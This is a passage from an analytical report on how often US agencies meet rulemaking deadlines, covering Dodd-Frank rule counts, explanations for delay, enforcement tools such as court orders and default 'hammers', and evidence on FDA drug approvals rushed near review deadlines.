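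Together, the two stages take nearly three years from law to final rule. This estimate is rough, since the figures come from different agencies and periods, but it is nearly three times as long as a one-year statutory deadline. The time varies greatly by agency. For rules proposed in 1995 or later, the second stage alone averaged 175 days at the Commerce Department, 517 at the EPA and 642 at the Justice Department.

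### The Dodd-Frank rules, year by year

The Dodd-Frank Act created a large batch of deadlines that can be tracked from the start. The president signed it on July 21, 2010, and it left most details of the new financial regulation to some 30 agencies, according to American Banker's *Dodd-Frank*. The law firm Davis Polk kept a running count and found 398 required rules, only 280 of which had specified deadlines, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Dodd-Frank by the numbers* (2014). American Banker noted that more than half of the roughly 400 rules and studies were not due until 2012 or later. Wu therefore overstates the pressure on agencies by describing the act as requiring more than 400 rules within one year.

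Many Dodd-Frank deadlines still fell in the first year. By July 1, 2011, regulators had finished 38 rules and missed 26 deadlines, and another 122 deadlines fell in the following three months, according to Parker Poe's *Dodd-Frank Act Progress Report* (2011). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had to write 56 rules, and one of its members, Scott O'Malia, said "we're not going to complete the work in the timetable Congress set." As the first anniversary approached, Davis Polk projected that missed deadlines would reach 131, with 105 of them missed in three weeks, according to InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011).

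The table uses Davis Polk's count from that point on. The figures for the second and sixth years are from the firm's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) and *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016). Those for the third and fifth years appeared in beSpacific's *Davis Polk* (2013), theMReport's *Dodd-Frank* and InvestmentNews' *Dodd-Frank Act's 5th anniversary*.

| Anniversary | Required rules that were final | Deadlines that had passed | Passed deadlines still without a final rule |
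|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2011 (projected) | 49 of about 400 (12%) | – | 131 |
| Second, 2012 | 123 of 398 (31%) | 221 | 136 (62%) |
| Third, 2013 | 158 of 398 (40%) | 279 | 172 (62%) |
| Fifth, 2015 | 247 of 390 (63%) | 271 | 79 (29%) |
| Sixth, 2016 | 274 of 390 (70%) | 271 | 61 (23%) |

The improvement in the last column after 2013 comes mostly from agencies finishing overdue rules, since almost every deadline had already passed by then. Davis Polk counted a deadline as missed only while the rule was unfinished, so a rule that arrived three years late moved from "missed" to "met". By the end of 2014, the share missed had dropped to 36.5 percent in Davis Polk's *Q4 2014 Dodd Frank Progress Report*.

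By July 2013, agencies had finished the rules for 107 of the 279 deadlines that had passed, or about 38 percent. Some of those rules were late, so the share finished on time was lower than that, and below Atherley's average for all federal rules.

Progress also slowed. In the three months after the Dodd-Frank Act's fifth anniversary, agencies finished about two more of the required rules, judging by the total of 249 finished rules in Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2015). Six years after the act passed, they had not proposed 80 of the required rules, including 32 whose deadlines had passed.

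Even the basic totals differ between trackers. A House committee's tracker, which Wu cites, lists only 224 rules as written by May 2023, and not all of those were final. Davis Polk had counted 274 final rules seven years earlier. The two trackers must define a required rule differently. Davis Polk also lowered its total from 398 to 390, so small year-to-year changes may reflect the counting method more than the agencies' work.

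### How the method changes the count

Honest counts of how often agencies meet deadlines can differ widely. Suppose Congress orders ten rules by a certain date. By that date, agencies have finished three in the ordinary way and issued an interim final rule for a fourth. Congress extends the deadline for a fifth, and the agency meets the new date. Agencies issue two more rules a year late and never issue the other three.

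A researcher who counts only ordinary final rules issued by the original date would report a success rate of 30 percent. One who accepts the interim rule and leaves out the extended deadline, much as Atherley does, would report four out of nine, or 44 percent. One who checks two years later whether a rule exists would report 70 percent. All three counts are correct, but only the first two measure whether the rules were on time.

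Formal extensions can hide the longest delays. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set national standards for identity documents in the REAL ID Act. The government kept extending the deadline for compliance, until the date for full enforcement was 17 years after the first compliance deadline (Sylvester, 2024). Although this deadline was for complying with a law rather than writing a rule, both kinds of deadline pose the same measurement problem. Researchers who compare the outcome with the latest official date may find no delay. Measuring from the original date is much more accurate, though it treats a delay that legislators chose as the agency's failure.

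Partial work raises a similar problem. Some statutory deadlines require only a proposal, and Atherley counts meeting one of those as a success even if the final rule comes years later. Yackee and Yackee count a statute as answered once an agency has issued one rule under it, even if the statute called for several. That is reasonable for testing whether an agency responded at all, but it would be far too generous as a measure of whether the agency issued every required rule.

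Rules that are never issued are the hardest to account for when measuring how often agencies meet deadlines. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, by Bertelli and Doherty, covers all rules with statutory deadlines in the Unified Agenda from 1995 to 2012 and treats failure to issue a rule as the extreme form of missing a deadline. This seems right, because leaving out unfinished rules makes agencies look more punctual, especially those that abandon their hardest tasks.

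### Missed deadlines can still save time

None of these counts shows whether deadlines make agencies finish rules sooner. An agency can miss a deadline and still finish earlier than it would have without one. For example, if a rule would have taken three years with no deadline, the agency might finish it in two because Congress demanded it in one. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to compare rules that had deadlines with rules that did not.

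Gersen and O'Connell made such a comparison in their letter, using rules that agencies had proposed and then completed. The deadlines were set by statutes or courts, and the figures are the average number of days from proposal to final rule.

| Rules | With a deadline | Without a deadline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1983–2008 | 437.3 | 454.5 | 17.2 |
| Significant, 1995–2008 | 487.3 | 508.0 | 20.7 |
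| Not significant, 1995–2008 | 310.8 | 395.1 | 84.3 |

Agencies finished routine rules about 21 percent faster when they had a deadline, but significant rules only 4 percent faster, so the deadlines that matter most to Congress seem to speed up this stage least. The difference for all rules together is also small, probably in part because deadlines fall more often on significant rules, which take longer anyway. A gain of three weeks is tiny compared with the average overrun of 508 days for significant rules.

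These figures may miss much of the benefit of deadlines, however, because they measure time only from the proposal. If a deadline persuaded an agency to begin two years earlier, the figures would not reflect it. The comparison also leaves out interim final rules that take effect without a prior proposal. These may be among the fastest rules, and Gersen and O'Connell found in their earlier article that agencies use interim final rules more often when they have a deadline.

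Yackee and Yackee's data also provide limited evidence about the earlier stage, whether a statute leads to any final rule at all. Only 27 of their 390 statutes contained a deadline, all from 1967 or later. In one of their statistical models, which holds other features of the statute and the political situation constant, a deadline raises the chance of at least one final rule from 39 to 60 percent. That would be a much larger benefit than three weeks, because it means getting a rule instead of none. But the estimate is shaky because so few statutes had deadlines. It passes only a lenient statistical test, and in the simplest version of the model the effect is not statistically significant.

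A study of the EPA suggests the opposite. Twice a year, the agency had to publish the dates on which it expected to propose and finish its rules. *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda* (Groseclose 1994) compared these forecasts with what happened to Clean Air Act rules between October 1989 and October 1992. The EPA missed 86 percent of its forecast dates for proposals, by almost five months on average. It did little better with final rules, although most of the work should have been done by then. It revised more than 80 percent of those forecasts, usually moving them back by nearly six months, and missed the dates by nearly four months on average. The agency described its dates as "honest estimates", which Groseclose found hard to believe.

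About 44 percent of these rules had a statutory deadline, and the EPA postponed and missed its forecast dates for them about as often as for the rest. Groseclose concludes that Congress can't control an agency's priorities by setting deadlines, but this goes further than the evidence allows, because the study measures how far the agency fell behind its own forecasts, not how long the rules took. If officials forecast earlier dates for rules with deadlines, they could finish those rules sooner and still miss the forecasts just as often. Atherley cites research by Lavertu and Yackee suggesting that agencies do become too optimistic in this way. The three years Groseclose studied also include the period just after the 1990 amendments, when the EPA suddenly had an enormous amount of new work.

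Gersen and O'Connell point out that an agency has limited staff and money, so a deadline moves resources toward the rules that have one and away from those that do not. If that slows the other rules, the gap in speed between the two groups widens even when the agency as a whole is working no faster. Some of the 84 days that agencies appear to save on routine rules may therefore reflect delays to other rules.

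## Why deadlines slip and what makes them hold

Agencies miss deadlines for many reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Mastrodimos lists legal procedures, the volume of data to analyze, presidential orders, thin resources and pressure from competing interest groups. Officials may also delay on purpose, to protect a rule from its opponents or to avoid writing one they dislike. The threat of a penalty can get stalling officials to act, but it doesn't fix a staff shortage.

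### Dates that nobody could meet

Congress once gave the EPA six months to issue hazardous-waste permits to industrial plants. In 1979 John Quarles, a former deputy administrator of the agency, told a Senate subcommittee that the likelihood of the program running smoothly in that time was "nil". Congress sets such dates partly because it knows little about how long the work will take. Wu adds that a very short deadline can be politically convenient after a crisis. Legislators get credit for demanding quick action, and the agency gets most of the blame when the rule is late.

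Party control matters too. MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, studied laws from 1995 to 2014 and found that Congress was more likely to set rulemaking deadlines under unified government, when one party holds both chambers and the presidency. Such control seldom lasts, so the majority wants agencies to finish the rules before an election puts its opponents in charge of them. They also found that agencies finished rules faster under unified government, and faster still when there was a deadline. These deadlines may still slip more often than others, because the motive for setting them has nothing to do with how long careful work takes, and an agency can speed up and still be late. But the finding suggests that a deadline works better when the president and Congress both want the rule.

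Short deadlines can't explain the longest delays. The EPA has missed some deadlines by more than 20 years, which is far longer than any rule needs. When an agency is more than ten years late, Wu finds it plausible that the agency disagrees with the law or has kept putting other work first.

### Too many dates for the staff

The planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, had a deadline without the money to meet it. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process the Energy Department's license application, which arrived in 2008, but repeatedly failed to fund the work, and the commission missed its deadline. Mastrodimos reports that by 2012 the department had about $25 million left and expected to need $14 million a month. That would have paid for less than two months of a process that was going to take years.

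More often, an agency could meet any one of its deadlines but not all of them together. The hazardous-waste law of 1984 alone set at least 44 deadlines for the EPA. In 2018, a judge considering whether to add more deadlines under a different law noted that two other courts had already ordered the agency to finish rules for 33 categories of polluters. Seven were due by December 2018, twenty by March 2020 and six by June 2020. Each judge rules on only one case, and each order can look achievable when compared with the agency's whole budget.

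Wu writes that an agency short of staff can take people from other work, miss the deadline, or meet it with a weaker rule that a court is more likely to strike down. The Fish and Wildlife Service tried another option. Between 2005 and 2015, it faced 141 deadline suits over its work under the Endangered Species Act, involving 1,441 species. In 2011 it asked Congress to cap its funding for that work, and an official explained, "We would essentially use that as our defense for not doing more". The agency's willingness to limit its own funding for this purpose suggests that its deadlines no longer bore any relation to its resources.

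Lawsuits over deadlines also influence which rules come first. *Deadline Citizen Suits*, a study that the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute promotes, argues that Congress put too many deadlines into the Clean Air Act. Citizens' right to sue over missed dates was supposed to keep special interests from capturing the agency, but according to the study, it has let different ones capture it instead. "Capture" is a strong word for winning lawsuits over dates that Congress set, but an agency that can't meet every deadline will tend to work first on those it has been sued over, and these may not be the ones that matter most to the public.

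How an agency organizes its staff may matter as well as how many people it has. In *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, Carrigan and Mills (2019) studied economically significant rules proposed over a four-year period and found that agencies finished them sooner when people from a broader mix of jobs were closely involved. Perhaps lawyers, economists and engineers who work together from the start find problems earlier. But agencies may also assign broader teams to the rules they most want to finish, in which case the mix of staff wouldn't be the cause.

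### Steps that wait on other people

A major American rule typically goes from the agency's draft to a White House review, then to public comment, then to the agency's answers and revisions, and finally to a second White House review. Suppose each of these five steps has an 85 percent chance of finishing on time, the chances are independent, and a delay at any step makes the whole rule late. The chance that the rule is on time is then

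0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.44,

or about 44 percent. For the rule as a whole to have an 85 percent chance, each step would need a chance of about 97 percent. So an agency can be fairly reliable at everything it does and still miss most of its deadlines.

The result happens to be close to the 47 percent that Atherley found for federal agencies, but a different guess about the steps would have given a different answer. The steps are also unlikely to be independent. If one shortage of lawyers slows all five, the delays will tend to fall on the same rules, so more rules will have no delays. In the extreme case, if the steps for each rule were either all on time or all late, 85 percent of rules would meet their deadlines. Spare time in the schedule also helps, because the agency can make up for a slow step later.

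Some of these steps are outside the agency's control. The Dodd-Frank Act gave several financial regulators nine months from July 2010 to write rules on executive pay. Four of them proposed a version in May 2024, about 13 years after the deadline. *Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026) reports that the regulators have never finished one. Companies preparing for the EU's AI Act also had to wait for technical standards that came late.

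Outside review may cause less delay than people assume. An essay on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell collects several earlier studies that found little effect. Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong examined 150 EPA rules in 1992 and found little meaningful link between White House review and how long a rule took. In 2000, Bill Jordan studied 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies and found that this did not significantly impede the agencies' policy goals. Stuart Shapiro compared matched states with different procedural hurdles in 2002 and found that party politics affected the pace of rulemaking but procedures did not. These studies are old, and two of them are small. Each also measures the typical rule, so long delays are still possible when a reviewer strongly objects. But Shapiro's result suggests that research on delay should consider officials' political goals as well as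 the procedures they must follow.

### Delay as a choice

Officials sometimes gain by waiting. Potter's *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* summarizes a study of more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus, published in full as *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017). Potter used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a rule still pending at the start of a period will be finished during it. Rulemaking slowed significantly when the president, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with the agency, and perhaps to punish it. Agencies hurried to finish when conditions were favorable.

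Potter found that neither the complexity of contested rules nor extra effort by officials, such as gathering more evidence or answering critics more carefully, could account for the delay. Agencies seemed to be waiting for the politics to improve rather than using the time to deliberate. Some of the waiting may not have been the agency's choice, since a hostile White House can also hold up a draft, but that kind of delay doesn't improve a rule either.

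Potter connects this to the puzzle of why agencies rarely change their rules much between proposal and final version, even though powerful people keep asking them to. Officials who can wait until a critic leaves office have less need to make concessions. A rule that spends three years as a draft and comes out almost unchanged may therefore have had very little deliberation.

The decision to wait can be put as a comparison. An agency gains by waiting when

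benefit of delay > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

Suppose a delay is worth 10 to the agency, the penalty for missing the deadline is 40, and the chance of being penalized is 20 percent. The expected penalty is 8, so the agency waits. If advocacy groups begin to sue over every missed deadline and the chance rises to 50 percent, the expected penalty becomes 20 and the agency does better to finish on time. The comparison only applies to an agency that could meet the date if it tried, because one that can't will face the penalty and still be just as late.

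The penalties for missing a deadline are weak in practice. A late agency may face a lawsuit, bad press and some damage to its officials' careers. Judges can hold officials in contempt for defying a court order, and even fine or jail them, but an official deciding whether to let a deadline pass has little reason to fear this. Wu cites research that found only four cases in which judges briefly jailed federal agency officials. One judge brought contempt charges against more than 80 individual government employees in a dispute with the Interior Department, but legal scholars remember this mainly as an excess.

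Bertelli and Doherty explain missed deadlines less by calculation about penalties than by ordinary management. In *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, they argue that managers try to optimize an agency's list of rules within the limits of the agency's capacity and each rule's political feasibility. They also distinguish political time from administrative time. A six-month delay might matter little to the staff writing a rule, for instance, but a great deal if an election falls within it. On this view, managers who miss a deadline may have put a rule that was ready and politically feasible ahead of one that was neither. This account is more sympathetic than Potter's, though both imply that a statutory deadline is only one of the things officials consider.

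### Court orders

When no statute sets a date, judges decide whether a delay is reasonable by weighing its length, whom it harms, the agency's other priorities and any evidence of bad faith. These cases are hard to win, but in 1983 a federal appeals court held that a three-year delay on a workplace safety rule was unreasonable and gave the agency 30 days to propose one.

Courts disagree about what a judge must do when an agency misses a statutory deadline. Federal appeals courts covering much of the western United States have held that a judge must order the agency to act. Elsewhere, judges have more discretion. An influential decision from Washington allows an agency extra time if meeting the deadline would unduly jeopardize other essential programs or is technologically impossible. A judge can also demand intermediate steps and progress reports.

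Agencies keep judicial deadlines much more often than statutory ones. Atherley's study for R Street attributes part of the difference to how the law treats the two kinds of deadline and to Congress's incentives to engage in oversight. When an agency misses a statutory deadline, nothing happens until somebody sues, whereas a judge who already knows the case can call the agency back to explain why it missed a judicial one. The court order raises the chance of a penalty much more than the size of the penalty. Atherley recommends making statutory deadlines directly enforceable and oversight easier. That might help, but statutory deadlines would probably still be less reliable, because judicial deadlines also come later and are often negotiated with the agency.

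The same reasoning helps explain why agencies set deadlines for themselves, since outsiders can use them to take an agency's future leaders to court. Mastrodimos found only a handful of these deadlines. Some require the agency to write a specific rule, publish one that is nearly finished or repeal an old one, and others are standing deadlines for carrying out a regulation's requirements. Litigation takes up staff time, and the agency loses some freedom to respond to new problems. Officials who expect their successors to stall may accept these burdens, since they fall mostly on the successors.

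The legal basis for enforcing these deadlines is rather shaky. Most courts rely on a doctrine, named after the Supreme Court case *Accardi*, that an agency must follow its own rules. Mastrodimos argues that Supreme Court precedent does not support applying the doctrine to deadlines the way lower courts do, and proposes a different justification based on the rule of law. If the Supreme Court took up the question and disagreed with the lower courts, a self-imposed deadline would have little legal force.

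### Money

Congress can also use an agency's budget to enforce a deadline. In a 1988 spending law for the Transportation Department, it withheld a percentage of the budget for certain offices until the department issued a final rule. A penalty like this needs no lawsuit and falls on the officials responsible for the delay. But it makes sense only if they are stalling, because withholding money from an office that is late for lack of staff will delay it further.

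Giving an agency more money in return for speed avoids that problem. The best-known example is the fees drug companies pay to fund faster reviews of new medicines. Wu is wary of applying the idea to single rules. Congress may not think one deadline important enough to justify extra funding, and a bonus for the whole agency could lead its managers to neglect other duties to meet that deadline.

### Hammers

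A default outcome works differently because it takes effect if the agency fails to decide. The 1984 hazardous-waste law banned the disposal of certain wastes on land unless the EPA determined within 32 months that the ban was unnecessary to protect health and the environment. For disposal in deep injection wells, the agency had 45 months to issue rules before a ban applied. Congress made these default bans, known as hammers, strict so that companies relying on cheap disposal would need the agency to act. Delay usually benefits regulated companies, but here it would have taken away a method of disposal.

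The nutrition-labeling law of 1990 had a milder default. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not issue final rules within 24 months, its own proposed rules would become binding. The FDA had little to fear from this. The pressure fell on those who wanted to change the proposal, because blocking the final rules would leave them with the FDA's draft. In *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, Magill (1995) studied how officials wrote the rules and found that the default pushed the agency to settle the main issues. It also considerably strengthened the FDA, which wanted to overhaul food labels, against both the food companies and other parts of the executive branch.

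How strongly a hammer penalizes a missed deadline therefore depends on who dislikes the default. An agency that wants strict regulation may be content to let a ban take effect. An agency that wants no regulation could undermine the 1990 kind of hammer by proposing weak rules and letting them become final. To prevent that, Congress would have to write the default itself, as it did in 1984. Hammers also have drawbacks whatever the default is. Magill noted that they draw resources from an agency's other work and make its timetable inflexible, which is a serious problem if important evidence arrives shortly after the deadline.

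Lipton thinks the main benefit of a hammer today is that it discourages companies from challenging new rules in court. They now do so routinely, and if they win there is usually no rule. With a hammer, the default would take effect instead. Suppose a rule costs an industry 50 and the default would cost it 80. Overturning the rule would save the industry 50 if there were no default, but would cost it a further 30 if there were one. The industry then has good reason to help write a workable rule and not challenge it afterwards.

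The mortgage provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act are a rough comparison. Congress wrote strict standards into the statute, including a duty on lenders to check that borrowers could repay. Many of these would take effect automatically 18 months after the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened unless it issued its own rules first. The mortgage industry responded with large amounts of data and argument. For example, lenders warned that the proposed treatment of fees would make small loans scarcer or more expensive, and asked the bureau to exclude all fees on these loans from the calculation. The bureau refused but revised the limits for small loans. This is good evidence of deliberation under a deadline, because outsiders supplied information and the bureau changed its draft in response. No lawsuits followed, and mortgage trade groups later asked the Supreme Court to preserve the rules.

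Congress told the Federal Reserve only to keep the fees that merchants pay on debit card purchases "reasonable and proportional" to costs. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction in 2010, then set it at 21 cents plus a small percentage in 2011. Lipton suggests that the Fed may have raised the cap because it feared banks would sue. Merchants sued instead, seeking a lower cap, and lost. The Supreme Court allowed a second lawsuit to proceed in 2024, and a judge in North Dakota struck down the rule in that case in 2025. The case is now on appeal.

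This comparison is suggestive, but two cases aren't enough to show that the hammer made the difference. Mortgage lending had just caused a financial crisis, so lenders were in a poor position to resist. The debit-card lawsuits also don't fit the theory well, because they came from merchants who thought the rule too generous to banks, not from an industry trying to escape regulation. A low default cap might have satisfied those merchants, but the banks would have had more reason to fight it. Lipton, who works on financial regulation at the progressive Roosevelt Institute, favors strong rules, but a hammer could just as easily lead to weak ones if Congress chose a lenient default.

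Lipton mentions AI among the subjects on which Congress will be tempted to leave hard choices to agencies, and warns that delegating without hammers may be close to not regulating at all. But legislators often delegate because they can't agree on a rule, and they would have to agree on one to write a hammer. Lipton answers that the default can be rough, such as a single number or a simplified scheme, because the agency can modify it. A rough default would be easier to write for a debit-card fee than for the safety of a new technology, where people disagree about what to measure. A ban on releasing certain models would be simple to write, but legislators might well repeal it before it took effect.

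### Penalties that legislators set for themselves

In 2011, Congress set a deadline for a joint committee of both parties, known as the supercommittee, to agree on a plan for reducing the federal deficit. To press the committee to agree, Congress arranged for automatic cuts to both military and domestic spending if the committee failed, so that each party would lose something it valued. The committee reached its deadline without an agreement.

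The penalty was large and looked certain, but the people it threatened had the power to change it. A default is much more reliable when one institution sets it for another. The EPA could not repeal the hazardous-waste law, but Congress could always pass another budget law. It also had plenty of time to do so, because the cuts were due to start more than a year after the committee's deadline. Congress later postponed the cuts and then reduced them, though they did partly take effect. Colorado's legislators were in a similar position with their AI law, since they could move its start date whenever they could not agree on anything else.

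Negotiators tend to leave agreement until the end, even when they can't change the deadline. In bargaining experiments published in 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker had pairs of people negotiate how to divide a prize within a fixed time. If they failed to agree, neither got anything. A large share of the agreements came in the last moments before the deadline, and some pairs ran out of time. The pattern appeared when the researchers changed other features of the game, too.

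A likely reason is that an early concession gives something away before the other side has shown how much it would concede. Waiting carries almost no risk until the final moments. If both sides reason this way, they will settle late, and a small misjudgment will leave them with no agreement. Legislators differ from laboratory subjects in many ways, including that they can extend the deadline. But Colorado and the EU also changed their AI laws only shortly before the old deadlines.

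This bunching matters almost as much for deliberation as lateness does. A legislature with a year to decide may spend eleven months restating its positions and write the text in the last few weeks, when outsiders have little chance to comment on it. A longer deadline might only delay the rush. Setting earlier dates for publishing the evidence and a first draft seems more promising. Judges do something similar when they demand progress reports from an agency that has missed a deadline. Negotiators might still reach the final bargain at the last moment, but the public would already have seen what they were bargaining over.

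### Rewarding punctuality and excusing delay

Wu proposes that Congress reward agencies for meeting deadlines rather than penalize lateness. Judges normally review the data and reasoning behind an agency's rule. If the agency met its deadline, the statute could remove that review entirely or limit it to a short list of factors. An agency that missed the deadline would face ordinary review. An understaffed agency now has to choose between being sued for lateness and being sued for a hasty rule, and the proposal would largely remove the second risk.

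The obvious problem is that this test is one of the main reasons agencies keep a record of their reasoning. Wu accepts that agencies may make worse choices without it, but argues that this should be weighed against the harm done by delay. Agencies would still face some checks, such as review by other parts of the executive branch. Wu would reserve the idea for cases where speed matters most and the agency is short of resources and broadly shares Congress's aims. These limits seem necessary, because an agency with plenty of time would have an incentive to do less careful work, and one hostile to the law could quickly issue a bad rule that nobody could effectively challenge. Within these limits, Congress would at least be saying openly and in advance that it prefers an adequate rule now to a better one later.

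Sunstein and Vermeule defend deferral when an agency has good reasons for it. In a passage that Wu cites, they suggest that because agencies have so few resources, there may be an implicit understanding that some deadlines are aspirations. If so, many of the missed deadlines in the statistics are less serious than they look. But companies and the public read the same statutes, and they can't tell which dates Congress meant to be binding.

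Giving reasons for an extension would address part of this problem. If an agency says it is waiting for a particular study, explains how the results could change the rule, and gives a date when it expects them, a judge or congressional committee can check each statement when that date arrives. An agency that cites only its other priorities gives them much less to check, and Potter's findings are a good reason not to take that explanation on trust.

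## Whether rules made under a deadline are better or worse

Drug approvals offer the best evidence on whether deadlines lead to worse decisions. The Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs under fixed deadlines, and researchers can count some of its mistakes years later, when a drug leaves the market or gets a severe warning on its label. Approving a drug isn't the same as making a rule, but most rules have no comparable record of mistakes, so studies of rulemaking rely on indirect measures such as the quality of an agency's analysis or whether the rule survives in court.

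### The drug-review clock

For two decades before 1992, FDA reviewers worked without a time limit. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to finish 90% of reviews by a target date. The target is six months after a company submits its application for a priority drug, which either treats a disease with no satisfactory alternative or significantly improves on existing drugs. For other drugs, the target was twelve months at first and ten from 1997.

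No law requires the agency to meet these dates. But according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Congress ties the renewal of the agency's power to collect fees to whether it meets them, and in 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs. Once a drug misses its date, it can no longer count toward the yearly goal, so reviewers have much less reason to hurry.

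In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) studied how deadlines affected the timing of FDA approval for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug that was still waiting. With a six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it dropped nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Priority drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth month while the deadline was twelve months, and in the tenth after Congress shortened it. A peak that moves with the deadline is hard to explain by anything else, so selection is only a minor concern for this finding, though a much bigger one for whether the bunched approvals were worse.

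### Safety problems in drugs approved just before the date

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, first tested this in a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The FDA approved 313 drugs between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within two months of the deadline. Of those 97, 14 percent later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label. The rate for the other 216 was 3 percent.

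The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five of the black box warnings", according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, but said the agency's own records had missed many more. He published the raw data and a 151-page memo. In the revised figures, which run to 2005, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. The revision reduced the estimated risk for drugs approved near the deadline from nearly five times that of other drugs to three times.

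Those percentages amount to about 13 problem drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At the second group's rate, the first would have had about four. The finding therefore depends on roughly nine drugs, which is why a dispute over a handful of warnings mattered so much.

The FDA also argued that its reviewers can reject a drug. "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, told CTV News, adding that the agency could deny approval if it had any question about safety. A rejection also meets the deadline, so a reviewer with doubts can finish on time without approving the drug. Carpenter replied that the deadlines are a proxy for pressure to approve. His list of troubled drugs approved near the deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

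The 2011 article covered a longer period and accounted for more of the differences between drugs. Carpenter and colleagues compared 337 drugs, allowing for the disease each one treated, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year of submission. Approval in the last two months before the deadline multiplied the odds of a later black-box warning by 3.27 and of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. The FDA and drug companies also issued more safety alerts about drugs approved in those two months.

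These ratios are multiples of the odds, but the article describes them as multiples of the probability, which slightly overstates the increase in risk. If an ordinary drug has a 5 percent chance of a black-box warning, its odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 3.27 gives odds of 0.172, which is a probability of about 14.7 percent (0.172 ÷ 1.172). That is 2.9 times the original risk, and close to the revised figures from 2008.

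Three economists, Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli of the FDA, then reworked the data in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the 2011 analysis contained clear errors and omitted obvious confounding variables, other factors that could explain both the timing and the safety problems. After they corrected the data and added such variables, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Because the link disappeared under reasonable changes, the 2011 finding is not secure. The deadline may still have had an effect, since so few drugs have severe problems that a study of this size could miss a real one.

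Selection could produce the whole pattern even if haste did no harm. Suppose 5 percent of straightforward drugs and 15 percent of difficult ones later cause trouble, however long the review takes. Without a deadline, the FDA approves the difficult drugs at scattered times over a year or two. With a deadline, it approves most of them in the last two months before the deadline. Drugs approved near the deadline then have a problem rate close to 15 percent and the rest a rate close to 5 percent, although no drug has become less safe. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching drugs with similar recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that no study of this kind can rule out unrecorded differences.

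Comparing all drugs approved before and after 1992 avoids this problem, because the month of each approval no longer matters. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. But the advocacy group Public Citizen found that 26.7 percent of drugs approved after the law eventually had a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal, up from 21.2 percent of those approved before it, according to FDAnews.

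These comparisons don't show what a deadline would do without the fees. The 1992 law brought in both, and the fees paid for reviewers, so better staffing may have made up for any harm from haste. The faults of recent drugs have also had less time to emerge, while doctors and regulators have become better at detecting them.

The most useful evidence on deliberation concerns the steps reviewers skipped. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those with a deadline were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that questions the evidence in public. Among drugs with a deadline, those approved close to it also seemed less likely to get this review, but the result was significant in only one of two statistical models. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about a rush to settle the wording of drug labels at the end of a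 review. A hurried label could plausibly lead to a black-box warning later, because the FDA adds these warnings when the original label proves inadequate.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may still have done more good than harm by getting medicines to patients sooner. They counted the problems that followed approval but not the people who would have suffered while waiting for a drug.

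### Rushing for dates that carry no penalty

Drug reviewers also hurry when no official deadline is near. Cohen, Gurun and Li (*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 percent of approvals came in December, more than twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines were associated with significantly more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

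This design handles selection better than a comparison based on the review clock, because the date of a holiday doesn't depend on how hard a drug is to review. Cohen told Pharmaceutical Technology that approvals jump before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and that they jump before Lunar New Year in China but not in the United States. Regulators still choose which files to clear first, but if they chose the easiest, the drugs approved before a holiday should be safer than average, and they were not. Some selection would remain if regulators used the holiday to get rid of cases that had dragged on for months.

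The researchers concluded that the FDA's official deadlines did not cause the extra harm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*. An FDA spokesperson said that almost 40 percent of approvals came in December in the 1980s and up to 1992, and that approvals have been more spread out since. If so, the user-fee system, which gives each drug its own deadline, may have broken up one large annual rush into many small ones. Without a formal deadline, officials may still hurry to finish by the end of the year.

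### The quality of the analysis behind a rule

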